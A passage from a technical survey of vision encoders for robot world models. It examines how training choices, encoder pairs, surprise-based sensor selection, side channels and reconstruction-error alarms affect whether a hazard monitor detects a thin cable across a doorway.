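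| Compression autoencoder | Cosmos Tokenizer, Wan VAE | Rebuilding the picture from a smaller latent | Layout, large areas of colour | Fine detail, if the latent is small |

These tendencies suggest that each encoder could miss the cable for a different reason. The caption of a corridor photograph would probably read "an office corridor" with or without the cable, so language supervision does little to make an encoder separate the two. A reconstruction loss does count the cable's pixels, but they are so few that an encoder with limited capacity can ignore them with almost no increase in the loss. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* that under latent video prediction, the JEPA approach, two inputs that differ only in surface statistics can have nearly the same target.

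The table is only a guide to what is worth testing. For instance, DINO responds to colour more than CLIP does, even though DINO's training changes the colours in copies of each image, which ought to make it ignore colour.

### How alterations during training create blind spots

Contrastive training from images alone shows most directly how an encoder acquires an invariance. The training program makes two altered copies of one image, for example by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring it. These alterations are called augmentations. The encoder produces a latent q for one copy and k⁺ for the other, and the loss is

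L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ) ],

where the sum runs over k⁺ and the latents of many other images, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as q moves closer to k⁺ than to the rest. If the copies differ in colour, the encoder can lower the loss by ignoring colour.

Blurring is the main augmentation to worry about, because a strong blur can erase a cable a few pixels wide from one copy of an image and leave it in the other. Training then rewards the encoder for giving both copies the same latent. Cropping has the same effect when only one crop contains the cable. Builders can remove these augmentations if they train their own encoder, or at least look up which ones were used if they download one.

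The right invariances depend on the task. Recognising a face is easier if the encoder ignores the tilt of the head, but measuring the tilt is then impossible. In earlier work, researchers trained a separate network for each group of invariances and combined them. Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2023), in *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision*, instead trained one network whose invariances can be changed through a setting it takes as an extra input. The setting is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each kind of augmentation, where 1 means the encoder should ignore that augmentation and 0 means it should be sensitive to it. For each training batch, the program picks a setting at random, applies only the augmentations that are switched on, and passes the setting to the encoder along with the images. One version has two switches, one for appearance (such as brightness,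 hue and blur) and one for spatial changes (such as cropping, flipping and rotation). Another has five switches and covers 26 combinations.

For a new task, the encoder stays frozen while brief training on labelled examples finds the invariance setting and a linear readout. With a ResNet-50 trained by the contrastive method MoCo, this raised R² for locating features in face photographs from 85.5% to 90.0% on one dataset and from 61.0% to 82.0% on another, but accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard object-recognition benchmark, fell from 84.6% to 81.3%. In a version trained with SimCLR, a related method, the learned invariances were stronger for recognition tasks than for tasks that involved locating features.

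A monitor could run such a network twice, once with appearance invariance and once with spatial invariance, to get two different latents from one set of weights. Nobody has tested this on hazards. The two passes would share all their training data, and the switches cover only the listed augmentations. There is no switch for thin objects, for example, so if both passes discarded a cable, the monitor would miss it.

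### Searching for images that one encoder confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced a way to find one encoder's blind spots by using another as a reference. The method compares latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two latents point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It searches two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. People then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Human volunteers answered 95.7% correctly, while most language-and-vision models of the time did worse than guessing.

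The questions fell into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and the presence of a specific feature. The study tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 image pairs per pattern to see whether larger encoders would solve the problem. A model scored a point if it matched both images in a pair to the right descriptions. The best model averaged 39.3%. The largest, with about 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3%, less than a model a fifth of its size. Larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. No model matched more than 4 of the 15 pairs for the presence of a specific feature, the pattern most like our cable.

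This search runs in one direction, so it can't find anything that DINOv2 misses. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different data, which might explain their differences as well as their training objectives do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed both limitations. They trained a CLIP and a DINO from scratch with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Linear probes on the two encoders reached 65.8% and 66.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark. They then collected image pairs with a similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other, searching in both directions.

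CLIP grouped images by the type of object or the words visible in them, even when the style changed, while DINO responded more to colour and style. A vision-language model built with CLIP answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly, compared with 40.0% for one built with DINO, though their scores on most other tasks were about equal. This gives some reason to include a language-supervised encoder such as CLIP in a monitor that has to notice written warnings, such as high-voltage signs.

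The two studies' results differ on orientation. *Eyes Wide Shut?* lists it among the patterns that CLIP misses, using DINOv2 as the reference, but Liu and colleagues found DINO less sensitive to orientation than their other encoder. The studies used different encoders and data. Natural image pairs also usually differ in several ways at once, so DINOv2 may have separated the two dogs by their backgrounds without encoding which way they faced. Paired scenes that differ only in the hazard detail avoid this ambiguity.

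A builder can run the same search on a robot's own recordings without labels. It is an easy way to find broad differences between two encoders, but it is unlikely to find the cable. A pair of images qualifies only if their latents in the reference encoder are very different, and a few pixels of cable will rarely change a whole-image latent that much. The thresholds also need adjusting for each encoder, since a score of 0.9 from one may be equivalent to 0.6 from another.

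How the system combines the two latents also matters. *Eyes Wide Shut?* fed a language-and-vision model a weighted sum of CLIP and DINOv2 features. Increasing DINOv2's share improved answers about visual detail until that share reached about three-quarters, but it made the model worse at following instructions. Giving the model both sets of features, interleaved, improved the visual answers without that loss.

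### Encoder pairs in robots

Robotics researchers have begun to combine encoders in world models, mostly to make robots better at their tasks. *World Guidance* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to predict its actions along with a compressed summary of the next few frames, made from the features of frozen encoders. The team compared three sets of encoders on two simulated robots.

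| Encoders | Google Robot, average success | WidowX, average success |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.5% | 49.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 69.4% | 63.5% |
| DINOv2 and Wan VAE | 70.9% | 58.4% |

DINOv2 worked best with the video autoencoder on the Google Robot and with SigLIP, the language-supervised encoder, on the WidowX. On the Google Robot, adding SigLIP didn't improve overall success. It raised success at opening and closing drawers but lowered it at moving one object near another. Su and colleagues credit SigLIP with better spatial precision, partly because it did better than the autoencoder at stacking blocks (33.0% against 29.2%). The WidowX scores move in steps of about 4 points, which suggests 24 trials per task, so that gap could be a single trial. The gain over DINOv2 alone, which stacked the blocks in 8.3% of trials, is more convincing. The experiment shows that a second encoder can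 improve the training targets, but it doesn't test two encoders running side by side, because the finished policy works from the current image and doesn't run these encoders.

Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran two encoders at once in *LaLa-World*. Their world model predicts the next latent from past latents and an action described in words, and a planner picks the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. In one experiment, they changed only the frozen encoder. In the two-encoder version, a single predictor received both latents and predicted both. The table shows results for three of their ten benchmarks and the average of all ten.

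| Encoder | Push-T | Meta-World reach | RoboCasa reach | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | 81.2 | 8.3 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| DINOv3 (large) | 52.1 | 75.0 | 12.5 | 53.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 9.4 | 37.3 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 80.2 | 77.1 | 43.8 | 63.0 |

The pair improved the average by more than 9 points over the better single encoder. Most of that gain came from avoiding the wrong encoder for a task. Knowing in advance which DINO encoder was better on each benchmark, and using only that one, would have given an average of 61.3. The remaining 1.7 points could be due to chance, because some benchmarks had as few as 12 trials. Avoiding the wrong encoder is still valuable for a monitor, since nobody knows in advance which hazard will appear.

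The two encoders in this successful pair had very different strengths, even though they come from the same family. They differ in size, version and the size of the patches they divide an image into. So a useful pair doesn't need encoders with different kinds of objective. SigLIP2, the only candidate with a different kind of objective, was the weakest alone, and Song and colleagues didn't test it as a partner. A builder with five candidates could find the best subset by retraining the system with each one, but this would take considerable compute.

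None of these experiments counted missed hazards. A planner whose encoder discards information about cables can still reach its goal in every trial if no trial includes a cable. The second encoder may also have helped by locating the robot's own gripper more precisely, which would be little evidence that it helps detect obstacles.

### An ensemble that flags unfamiliar images

Detecting unfamiliar images is closer to a monitor's job. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) combines three image classifiers. The first is an ordinary network trained on the familiar classes. The second compares CLIP's image latent with CLIP's latents for the class names and needs no training. The third is a linear probe on CLIP's image latents. The ensemble averages their class probabilities and treats an image as unfamiliar if no class gets a high probability. The second and third classifiers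 share an image encoder, so *COOkeD* tests two encoders with three readouts.

The scores in the table are AUCs in percent, so guessing scores 50%. In all three rows, the unfamiliar images are hard to detect because they are fairly similar to the familiar ones.

| Familiar images | Ordinary network | CLIP probe | CLIP with class names | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 77.7% | 76.9% | 75.1% | 82.2% |
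| Satellite photographs | 94.9% | 96.3% | 72.5% | 94.3% |
| Textures | 71.5% | 80.7% | 59.6% | 77.7% |

On the ImageNet objects, the three members were about equally good and the ensemble did better than any one of them, as one would expect if they make different mistakes. On the other two datasets, one member was much weaker, and the ensemble did worse than the CLIP probe alone. Three members together still carried at least as much information as one, but averaging in the weak member's output diluted it.

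Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared mixed ensembles with retrained copies of one network. When the training labels contained many errors, a ResNet-18 with CLIP scored 83.8% and three ResNet-18s scored 81.1%. On textures, the three ResNet-18s did better, scoring 83.3% against 82.4% for the mixed pair. CLIP classified textures poorly, so its difference from the ResNet was of little use there.

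### A different partner may be a weak one

A builder who requires encoders with different training objectives may have to accept one that is much worse. Alrasheed and colleagues compared four public video encoders of about the same size. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 were trained by latent video prediction, VideoMAEv2 by masked pixel reconstruction, and VideoPrism by a mixture of contrastive and masked training. The team trained the same kind of probe on each frozen encoder to recognise actions in short clips, then corrupted the clips with blur, snow, noise and other damage. V-JEPA 2.1 kept the most accuracy on five of the six corruptions.

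They also attached the same small predictor and planner to each encoder and had a simulated robot arm try to open a drawer and close a door. With clean images, the planner nearly always succeeded with either V-JEPA model and usually failed with VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2. With corrupted or partly hidden images, it completed 83 of 180 episodes with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2.

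Pairing V-JEPA 2.1 with VideoMAEv2 would satisfy a rule that calls for different training objectives, but on a snowy day VideoMAEv2 might add little except false alarms. It also can't be assumed to catch small details that V-JEPA models miss. In clips of people pretending to do something, where the clue can be a hand that closes on nothing, the V-JEPA models did better than VideoMAEv2, and their lead was largest on the subtlest actions.

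An encoder that is weak in these results could still be a useful partner. Alrasheed and colleagues measured each encoder alone, so they didn't estimate what one adds to another, and candidate B in the doorway example was the right choice despite being weak overall. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because the public encoders differ in their training data and input resolution too.

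This study and Pendharkar's measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Pendharkar tested whether the latent kept a detail of a clean image, and found that reconstruction kept every feature while the JEPAs lost the patch that determined the reward. Alrasheed's team tested whether the action was still readable from a damaged clip. An encoder that ignores surface appearance will do well on the second test, because it ignores damage such as snow on the lens. It may fail the first for the same reason, which is dangerous when the detail it discards is a film of oil on the floor.

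Screening encoders by cosine similarity can be misleading. When the team in the same study blanked out random blocks of the video, VideoPrism's latents kept a similarity above 0.98 to those of the undamaged clips, but the probe's accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's latents changed more, yet its probe still reached 46.1%. A latent that hardly changes may have lost information the monitor needs, so the final choice of a partner encoder should be based on probes and alarm tests in the weather and lighting where the robot will operate.

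### Other cameras, resolutions and sensors

If Z₁ and Z₂ both come from one image X, then I(H; Z₁, Z₂) can't exceed I(H; X), and adding more encoders of X doesn't change that limit. A new measurement can raise the limit, as the infrared camera did for the pan of hot wax.

The cheapest new measurement is often one that the robot already makes and then throws away. Most encoders take a small image, commonly 224 pixels wide, so the software shrinks each frame first. Take a cable 5 millimetres thick, three metres from a camera with a 90-degree field of view. The image spans six metres at that distance:

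- In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 3 millimetres, and the cable is 1.6 pixels thick.
- After the software shrinks the frame to 224 pixels, each pixel covers about 27 millimetres, and the cable fills less than a fifth of one pixel.

In the shrunken frame, the cable changes a pixel's brightness by less than a fifth of the contrast between cable and wall, which may be no more than the sensor noise. Any encoder that reads the shrunken frame starts with this loss. A crop 224 pixels wide from the original frame covers only 70 centimetres of the doorway, but it keeps the cable at its full thickness. Passing two such crops through the same encoder may therefore help the monitor more than running a second encoder on the shrunken frame.

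A larger input image helps only if the encoder uses the extra detail. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested three CLIP-type models at two input sizes each. With the larger input, one model's average score rose from 19.3% to 20.0%, while the other two fell from 37.8% to 37.0% and from 39.3% to 34.8%. The questions were about things like orientation and the number of objects, which are usually clear enough in a small image. The gain could be much larger for a hazard that is visible only in the larger image.

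A second camera can provide more information about a hazard when combined with the first than it does alone. Suppose the hazard is a cable less than a metre away. Both cameras show the cable, but a thin cable nearby and a thick one further off can look the same in either image. The monitor can calculate the distance from the shift between the two images. In the chain rule, I(H; Z₂ | Z₁) is then larger than I(H; Z₂). This works only if both encoders preserve the cable's exact position in the image, which many whole-image latents don't.

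Other sensors have blind spots of their own. A lidar measures distance with laser beams and works in the dark, but its beams have gaps between them. If neighbouring beams are 2 degrees apart vertically, the gap at three metres is about 10 centimetres, and a horizontal cable can hang between two beams without reflecting either. A builder should run the paired-scene test on each sensor's raw data before deciding that it covers for the camera. (Lidar can also direct an image encoder to the parts of a frame worth processing, but that is mainly a way to save compute.)

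### Choosing among views by surprise

With several views, some will sometimes be wrong because of glare, dirt or a broken cable. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, let the world model choose which views to use. Their measure of surprise is

S = KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ],

where h summarises the past and x is the current observation. The distribution p is the model's forecast of the latent before it receives x, and q is its estimate afterwards. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two distributions move apart. S is large when the observation forces a large change to the forecast.

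The agent uses the set of views with the smallest S. Trying every set would be slow, so the team uses a shortcut:

1. Compute the surprise of each view alone, with all the others blanked out.
2. Sort the views from most to least surprising.
3. Starting with all the views, blank out the most surprising one, then the next as well, and so on, computing the surprise each time.
4. Use the latent with the lowest surprise found in steps 1 and 3.

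With seven views, this takes 14 evaluations, compared with 127 for a full search of every possible set. The scores stayed close to those of the full search in most tests. During training, the team blanked out views at random so that a missing view would not itself be unusual input for the model.

They tested the method with DreamerV3, a world model that learns partly by reconstructing its observations. In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent had a lidar, a forward camera, a collision sensor and four overhead maps drawn by the simulator. In Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals without hitting hazards, it had three camera views. They corrupted some of the views with noise, glare, jitter, blockage or delay, and ran 15,000 steps for each result. As more of CARLA's sensors failed, up to five at once, the ordinary agent's score often fell to near zero or below. The agent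 that chose its views lost much less of its score and generally scored highest, although delayed images hurt every method.

The experimenters always left at least one sensor undamaged in these tests. In CARLA, that sensor could be an overhead map of the surrounding traffic, which a real car doesn't have. Whenever a view was surprising, it was because the experimenters had damaged it.

A hazard can also make a working view surprising. Suppose the camera shows a cable that the lidar missed and that was not there when someone drew the robot's map. The camera's surprise might be 9, and the lidar's and the map's 1 each. The procedure blanks out the camera, and the robot drives on with the two views that don't contain the cable. A hazard does not raise the surprise of an encoder that discards it, so choosing the least surprising view can favour an encoder that discarded the hazard. The method suits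 a controller that has to cope with broken sensors, but a monitor that used it unchanged could discard its only warning.

The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* comes closest to testing this danger. In the video game Crafter, the agent had six representations of the same scene, including an ordinary picture, a map of known dangers and a record of its own health. The team added enemies that the danger map didn't show, or made some cows attack like zombies. Choosing representations by surprise raised the agent's average score, but the team didn't report whether the agent had kept the representation that revealed the enemy.

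A classifier trained to recognise damaged images might help separate damage from danger, but one experiment suggests that it can't be trusted far beyond the kinds of damage it was trained on. The experiment used a single-sensor version of the method to compare surprise with a classifier trained on images with Gaussian noise, which is random variation in every pixel. When this noise affected three-quarters of the frames, the classifier's average driving score was 572, against 242 for surprise. With jitter instead of noise, the classifier scored −466 and surprise 72, though scores varied widely between runs. The multi-sensor method also lets the builder name views that the agent must always use, which would protect the camera from being blanked out but leave the agent exposed if the camera really failed.

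A monitor can avoid the conflict by computing its alarm from every view before anything is discarded, and leaving the selection to the controller. Another experiment in the supplement supports separating these two tasks. A simulated car met an event outside its training, such as a blocked road, and failed every time when it had no special response. When the experimenters ordered a response such as pulling over, the car still failed 63.29% of the time, because the strange images disrupted the latent that the driving policy relied on. The failure rate was 7.69% when the car also rejected those images and used its predicted latent. Filtering made the emergency manoeuvre far more reliable, but the filter did not trigger it.

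## Keeping the discarded detail in a separate channel

A second encoder keeps whatever its own training favoured, which may not include the cable. A side channel instead stores some or all of what the main encoder drops. Apart from raw video, all the side channels described below come from image generation. None of the studies tested one in a hazard monitor, so their usefulness for monitoring is inferred from how well they rebuild images.

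The usual measure of that is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, and MSE is the average squared difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one, then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE),

in decibels (dB). At 20 dB a typical pixel is wrong by 10% of the brightness range, and at 30 dB by about 3%. A perfect copy has an infinite PSNR.

### Detail from inside the encoder

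Encoders such as DINOv2 divide an image into patches and pass them through a stack of layers. Later layers retain less colour and texture, so detail missing from the final latent may still be present in an earlier layer, which the encoder computes anyway.

*DecQ* collects this detail with eight "queries", which are lists of numbers learned in training. Each query computes a weight for every patch at four layers of a frozen DINOv2, then takes the weighted sum of the patches' features. Information flows only from the patches to the queries, so the original latent doesn't change. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the latent and the queries together. The queries removed a little over half of the squared error, which is the rise from 19.13 to 22.76 dB mentioned earlier. With sixteen queries, PSNR reached 24.41 dB. Eight queries reached 23.47 dB when they read only the first four layers and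 20.72 dB when they read only the last four, so most of the recoverable detail was in the early layers.

Eight queries summarise the whole image, and they are trained to reduce the decoder's total error. Correcting the colour of a wall reduces that error far more than recording a thin cable in front of it. When the team grouped images by their queries, the images in each group shared colours and textures.

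*DINO-Tok* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps detail from an early layer separately for every patch. It compresses the features from layer 4 of a frozen DINOv3 to 64 numbers per patch and joins these to the 768 numbers per patch from the last layer. Adding the layer 4 features raised PSNR from 19.44 to 25.07 dB with a decoder of the same size. More than doubling the decoder's size while giving it only the last layer barely changed PSNR (19.56 dB), so the last layer's features were the limit, at least for this kind of decoder.

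They chose layer 4 as a compromise, because layers 1 to 3 gave more accurate reconstructions but made it harder to generate new images. A monitor doesn't generate images, so its builder could use the earliest layer, or several layers. Deixelberger and Steinberger tested a decoder that reads the sum of 23 layers of a large DINOv3 in *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026). It rebuilt street photographs at 26.8 dB, or 29.1 dB after training on more varied pictures. A decoder for only the last layer of a smaller DINOv3 reached 19.5 dB.

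### A small encoder for the remainder

SVG, the system in *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder*, recovers the missing detail from the image itself. Its residual encoder is trained with the decoder to reconstruct the image, so it learns to supply what the decoder can't get from the frozen DINOv3. With this encoder, PSNR rose from 18.82 to 24.25 dB. Jia and colleagues count 392 numbers per patch in the final latent. DINOv3 supplies 384 of them, which leaves only 8 for the residual.

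At first the decoder relied too heavily on the residual, and the residual's values had a different range from those of the DINOv3 features. The team rescaled the residual to match the features' mean and spread. This improved the generated images but lowered PSNR slightly, to 23.89 dB.

*DA-VAE* (Cai, You and colleagues, 2026) made a similar trade. It left an autoencoder's latent unchanged and added a detail encoder that reads the same image at twice the width and height. Without further guidance, the added channels filled with "noisy residuals", so the team added a training penalty that pulls them towards the structure of the old latent. Image generation improved a great deal, but PSNR fell from 29.23 to 28.53 dB.

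A monitor's builder should probably leave that penalty out, because it makes the side channel more like the main latent and would treat a cable missing from the main latent as a noisy residual. The larger input is more useful. In the doorway example from the previous section, the cable filled less than a fifth of a pixel in a frame 224 pixels wide. Doubling the frame's width brings that to a little over a third of a pixel, still far less than in the full-size frame.

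Retraining a copy of the encoder is another option. *DecQ* trained DINOv2 itself on reconstruction and reached a PSNR of 33.83 dB. It rejected this version because images generated from the new latents were very poor, but that would not matter for a monitor. The agent could keep the original encoder while the monitor used the retrained copy, though both would have to run.

### Keeping everything

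Any encoder f with a decoder g can become lossless if the system also stores the decoder's mistakes. For an image x, the latent is z = f(x) and the residual is

r = x − g(z).

Adding the residual r to the decoded picture gives back x exactly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* with FLUX2, an image autoencoder that reaches 34.33 dB without the residual. If an encoder loses the cable and its decoder draws a clear doorway, r contains the cable as a thin line, along with every other error in the picture, such as missing wood grain and blurred lettering.

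Xu and colleagues then trained an image generator on z and r together. With both at their ordinary scales, the images were much worse than with z alone, and a standard measure of image error rose from 10.18 to 52.31. Multiplying r by 0.01 lowered it to 11.66. The scaled residual still contains every pixel error, because dividing by 0.01 recovers r, but the generator gives it much less weight.

The same scaling would be dangerous in a monitor. If a prediction-error alarm sums squared differences over z and r, a change in the scaled residual would contribute one ten-thousandth as much as before. A linear probe wouldn't reveal the problem, because it can learn larger weights to compensate. In Xu's tests, scaling the residual barely changed a linear classifier's accuracy, from 6.6% to 6.4%.

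Raw video is the simplest side channel. It needs no training and keeps everything the camera recorded, so people can examine it with encoders developed later. It has to be the original frames at full size, though, since ordinary video compression can also blur a thin, faint line.

| Side channel | Where the detail comes from | PSNR without it | PSNR with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight queries (*DecQ*) | Four layers of the frozen encoder | 19.13 dB | 22.76 dB |
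| Early features (Jia and colleagues) | Layer 4 of the frozen encoder | 19.44 dB | 25.07 dB |
| Residual encoder (*Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder*) | The image | 18.82 dB | 23.89 dB |
| Exact residual (Xu and colleagues) | The image minus its reconstruction | 34.33 dB | Exact |
| Raw video | The camera | No reconstruction | Exact |

The three learned channels used different encoders and decoders, so the table can't show which channel is best. None of the figures is specific to cables.

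### Good pictures from frozen encoders

Some evidence suggests that a side channel may be unnecessary. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) dispute the common belief that encoders trained for recognition discard the detail needed to rebuild an image. They froze three such encoders, trained only a decoder for each, and measured the results with rFID, which compares the statistics of the original and rebuilt images after both have passed through a recognition network. Lower scores are better. MAE scored 0.16, DINOv2 0.49 and SigLIP2 0.53, all better than the 0.62 of SD-VAE, an autoencoder widely used in image generation.

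Yet DINOv2 does much worse than SD-VAE by PSNR. *DecQ* reports similar rFID scores for the two, 0.69 for the DINOv2 version and 0.61 for SD-VAE, but PSNRs of 19.13 and 26.90 dB. The DINOv2 reconstructions looked about as realistic but had about six times the squared error.

Both results can be true because rFID compares sets of images, whereas PSNR compares each image with its own reconstruction. Suppose half of a thousand doorways have a cable, and a decoder removes every real cable and draws one in each of the other doorways. The originals and reconstructions would have nearly the same statistics, so rFID would be close to zero even though the decoder was wrong about every doorway. PSNR is more relevant for a monitor.

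MAE does well on both measures. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* reports 25.04 dB for MAE, 20.09 dB for SigLIP2 and 18.10 dB for DINOv2 after brief decoder training. MAE was trained to fill in missing pixels, which favors keeping pixel detail. A side channel adds less if the main encoder was trained this way.

The choice of decoder also affects which details appear in the reconstructed image. Deixelberger and Steinberger gave the same DINOv2 features from 50 street photographs to two decoders. Their own decoder, trained on street scenes, reached 18.21 dB. The decoder from Zheng's team had never trained on driving images, but it reached 20.14 dB and reproduced sign text and window details that the first decoder lost. Someone who saw only the first decoder's images might have concluded that DINOv2 had discarded the text.

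### Why a convincing picture proves little

The opposite mistake is to see a detail in the rebuilt picture and conclude that it was in the latent. A decoder also learns what pictures usually contain. If it trains only to minimise squared error, its best output is the average of all the images that could have produced the latent:

g(z) = E[x | z].

If the latent contains no information about cables, and 1% of the doorways consistent with it have a cable in the same place, the best output is a clear doorway with a trace of cable at 1% strength. Many decoders also train against a second network that penalises unrealistic pictures, including those with faint cables, so they tend to draw a clear doorway with no trace of cable. In a building where nearly every doorway has a safety chain, such a decoder will tend to draw the chain even when someone has taken it down.

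Deixelberger and Steinberger show this kind of guessing. Their system edits the DINOv2 features of a video-game street so that the decoded picture looks like a photograph. Their decoder replaced the text on signs with invented text. They also ran two other groups' decoders on the edited features. One, which uses random sampling, changed a yellow car's colour and body. The other, which always returns the same picture for the same features, kept the car yellow. Any of these pictures could pass for a photograph of the street.

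A detail that a decoder reconstructs is better evidence of what the features contain if it would be hard to guess. The wording of an unfamiliar sign is arbitrary, so if a decoder gets it right from the features alone, the features almost certainly contained it. A correctly reconstructed hinge on a door frame isn't evidence of this kind, because most door frames have hinges and the decoder could have guessed it.

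The paired scenes from the earlier tests show more directly whether the latent keeps information about the cable. The tester decodes the latents of a doorway with and without the cable. If the two latents are equal, a decoder without random sampling must produce the same picture for both, however sharp that picture is. If a cable appears only in the picture decoded from the scene with the cable, and this holds across many doorways and cable positions, the latent contains that information. The same check works for a side channel if the tester decodes it together with the main latent.

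### A small hazard in a large average

Even if the side channel has kept the cable, the monitor still has to detect it. One way is to rebuild the frame from the main encoder alone and raise an alarm if the average reconstruction error is high. Deixelberger and Steinberger point out that large, smooth regions dominate such averages, while the failures are in fine detail.

Take a frame of 224×224 pixels in which the cable covers 0.1%, or about 50 pixels. The decoder draws plain wall there, and the cable's brightness differs from the wall's by half of the full range. Each cable pixel then adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared error, and the average over the frame rises by

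0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025.

At a PSNR of 22.76 dB, an ordinary frame has an average squared error of about 0.0053. The cable raises this error by less than 5%, which lowers PSNR by 0.2 dB. If the error varies across safe frames with a standard deviation of 20%, and the threshold lets 1% of safe frames trigger an alarm, a frame with the cable triggers an alarm about 1.8% of the time.

Scoring regions separately makes the cable easier to detect. If the frame is divided into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels and the cable is one pixel thick and crosses three of them, it covers 16 of the 256 pixels in each. The average error in each of those squares then rises by 0.0156, to about four times its ordinary level.

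But any of the 196 squares in a frame can now raise a false alarm. If each square has a 1% chance of doing so and the squares are independent, 86% of safe frames will raise at least one. To bring false alarms back to 1% of safe frames, the operator has to set the threshold so high that a safe square exceeds it only about once in 20,000.

Whether the cable still passes that threshold depends on how often ordinary squares have unusually large errors. Suppose the standard deviation of a square's error is as large as its mean. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the monitor would flag about 44% of frames with a cable, up from 1.8%. If they followed an exponential distribution, which has the same mean and spread but a longer tail, it would flag only about 1.3% of them, hardly more than its rate for safe frames. Real errors probably have a long tail, because hinges, lettering and patterned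 wallpaper are always hard to rebuild. Comparing each square with earlier squares of similar texture, or with the same place on earlier trips, would help more than dividing the frame more finely.

### When the detector copies the hazard

This calculation assumed that the rebuilt picture leaves the cable out. If the monitor rebuilds the frame from both the main latent and a working side channel, the cable appears in the rebuilt picture as well as the original, so the error at the cable is low. With an exact residual, the error is zero whatever the frame contains.

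Researchers who look for faults in manufactured goods know this problem as the identity shortcut. Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *BoRAD*, describe it for detectors with two networks. A frozen "teacher" extracts features from a photograph of a product, and a "student" that has trained only on normal products tries to reproduce them. The detector flags the places where the student fails. A student with enough capacity may learn to copy whatever it receives, scratches and cracks included. In the terms of the previous section,

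I(X; Z) ≈ H(X),

where H(X) is the total information in the input X, and Z is what the student passes on. The student has solved its training task perfectly, since copying works on every normal product, but it has learned nothing about what normal products look like.

A student is more likely to copy when normal inputs are more varied. Hoang and colleagues train one student on up to 30 kinds of product, and copying is easier than learning what each kind looks like. The detector on a robot that works in many rooms would have a similar problem. Cutting the student's capacity does not fully solve this, because a student with too little capacity may rebuild one kind of product with the appearance of another, which makes a normal product look faulty.

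They address this by training the student with learned prototypes, which represent typical patterns. One part of the training pulls the features at each position towards these prototypes, which makes unusual local detail harder to copy. Another part keeps different products apart. On a standard set of factory photographs, a measure of how closely the student copied faulty regions fell from 0.914 to 0.887, and the gap between the scores of faulty and normal pixels grew from 0.073 to 0.104. The method ranked faulty images above normal ones 99.1% of the time on that set and 87.4% of the time on a larger one. Hoang and colleagues warn that it may be less effective for subtle faults that look almost normal. A thin cable beside the straight edge of a door frame could be such a case.

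The shortcut may also help explain why autoencoder reconstruction error did so poorly in Ward's cable-handling experiment, although Ward and colleagues did not test this. Their autoencoder, Cosmos, is built to reconstruct almost any video, including one of a dropped cable.

The simplest precaution for a monitor with a side channel is to leave that channel out of the reconstruction the alarm uses, so that the alarm examines only the main encoder's residual. Another option is to train a separate, limited model of what the side channel normally contains in each kind of place, and raise the alarm when the contents don't fit. That model needs the same balance of capacity as Hoang's student.

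### Who reads the channel

While the robot is approaching the doorway, it still has the camera frame, so an exact residual or a raw recording gives a monitor no information it couldn't get from that frame. A compact side channel contains less information than the frame but may take less computation to process. Whether the robot stops depends on which program examines the detail and whether it does so in time.

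An automatic detector trained only on safe trips could, in principle, flag a hazard that nobody listed. But along with the cable, the side channel brings back leaf flicker, carpet texture and other irrelevant detail that the main encoder dropped. Reconstruction in Pendharkar's experiments likewise kept every irrelevant patch along with the one that decided the reward. Since a new poster on the wall and a cable across the door are both departures from normal, the detector will either stop the agent for many posters or have a threshold high enough to miss some cables.

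A supervised hazard classifier learns the difference from labelled examples. It can ignore the poster and respond to a pattern that would vanish in an average. It is the stronger choice for a known hazard, but can't be relied on for one missing from its training set. It also needs a suitable channel. In Cercola's driving tests, averaging features over the image hid some obstacles. This favours channels that keep separate features for every patch, as those of Jia and colleagues and SVG do, over a channel that uses eight queries for the whole image. A builder with labelled examples of cables could also use them while training the residual encoder, so that training favours using some of its few numbers for cables.

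With those labels, however, the builder could train a classifier directly on the full-size frame. The side channel is worth having for this purpose only if reading it takes less computation, or if one channel can serve several classifiers. The builder can easily compare the two approaches by training a classifier for each on the same labelled pairs and counting the cables each one misses at the same false-alarm rate.

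People are the most flexible readers, but they are usually the last to look. An investigator who watches the video after a collision can recognise a cable without any training examples and can tell whether the camera captured it, but by then the robot has already hit it. Hoang and colleagues recommend human review for factory inspection, where a suspicious part can wait on a shelf until someone looks at it. A robot moving at one metre per second has only three seconds before it reaches a cable three metres away.

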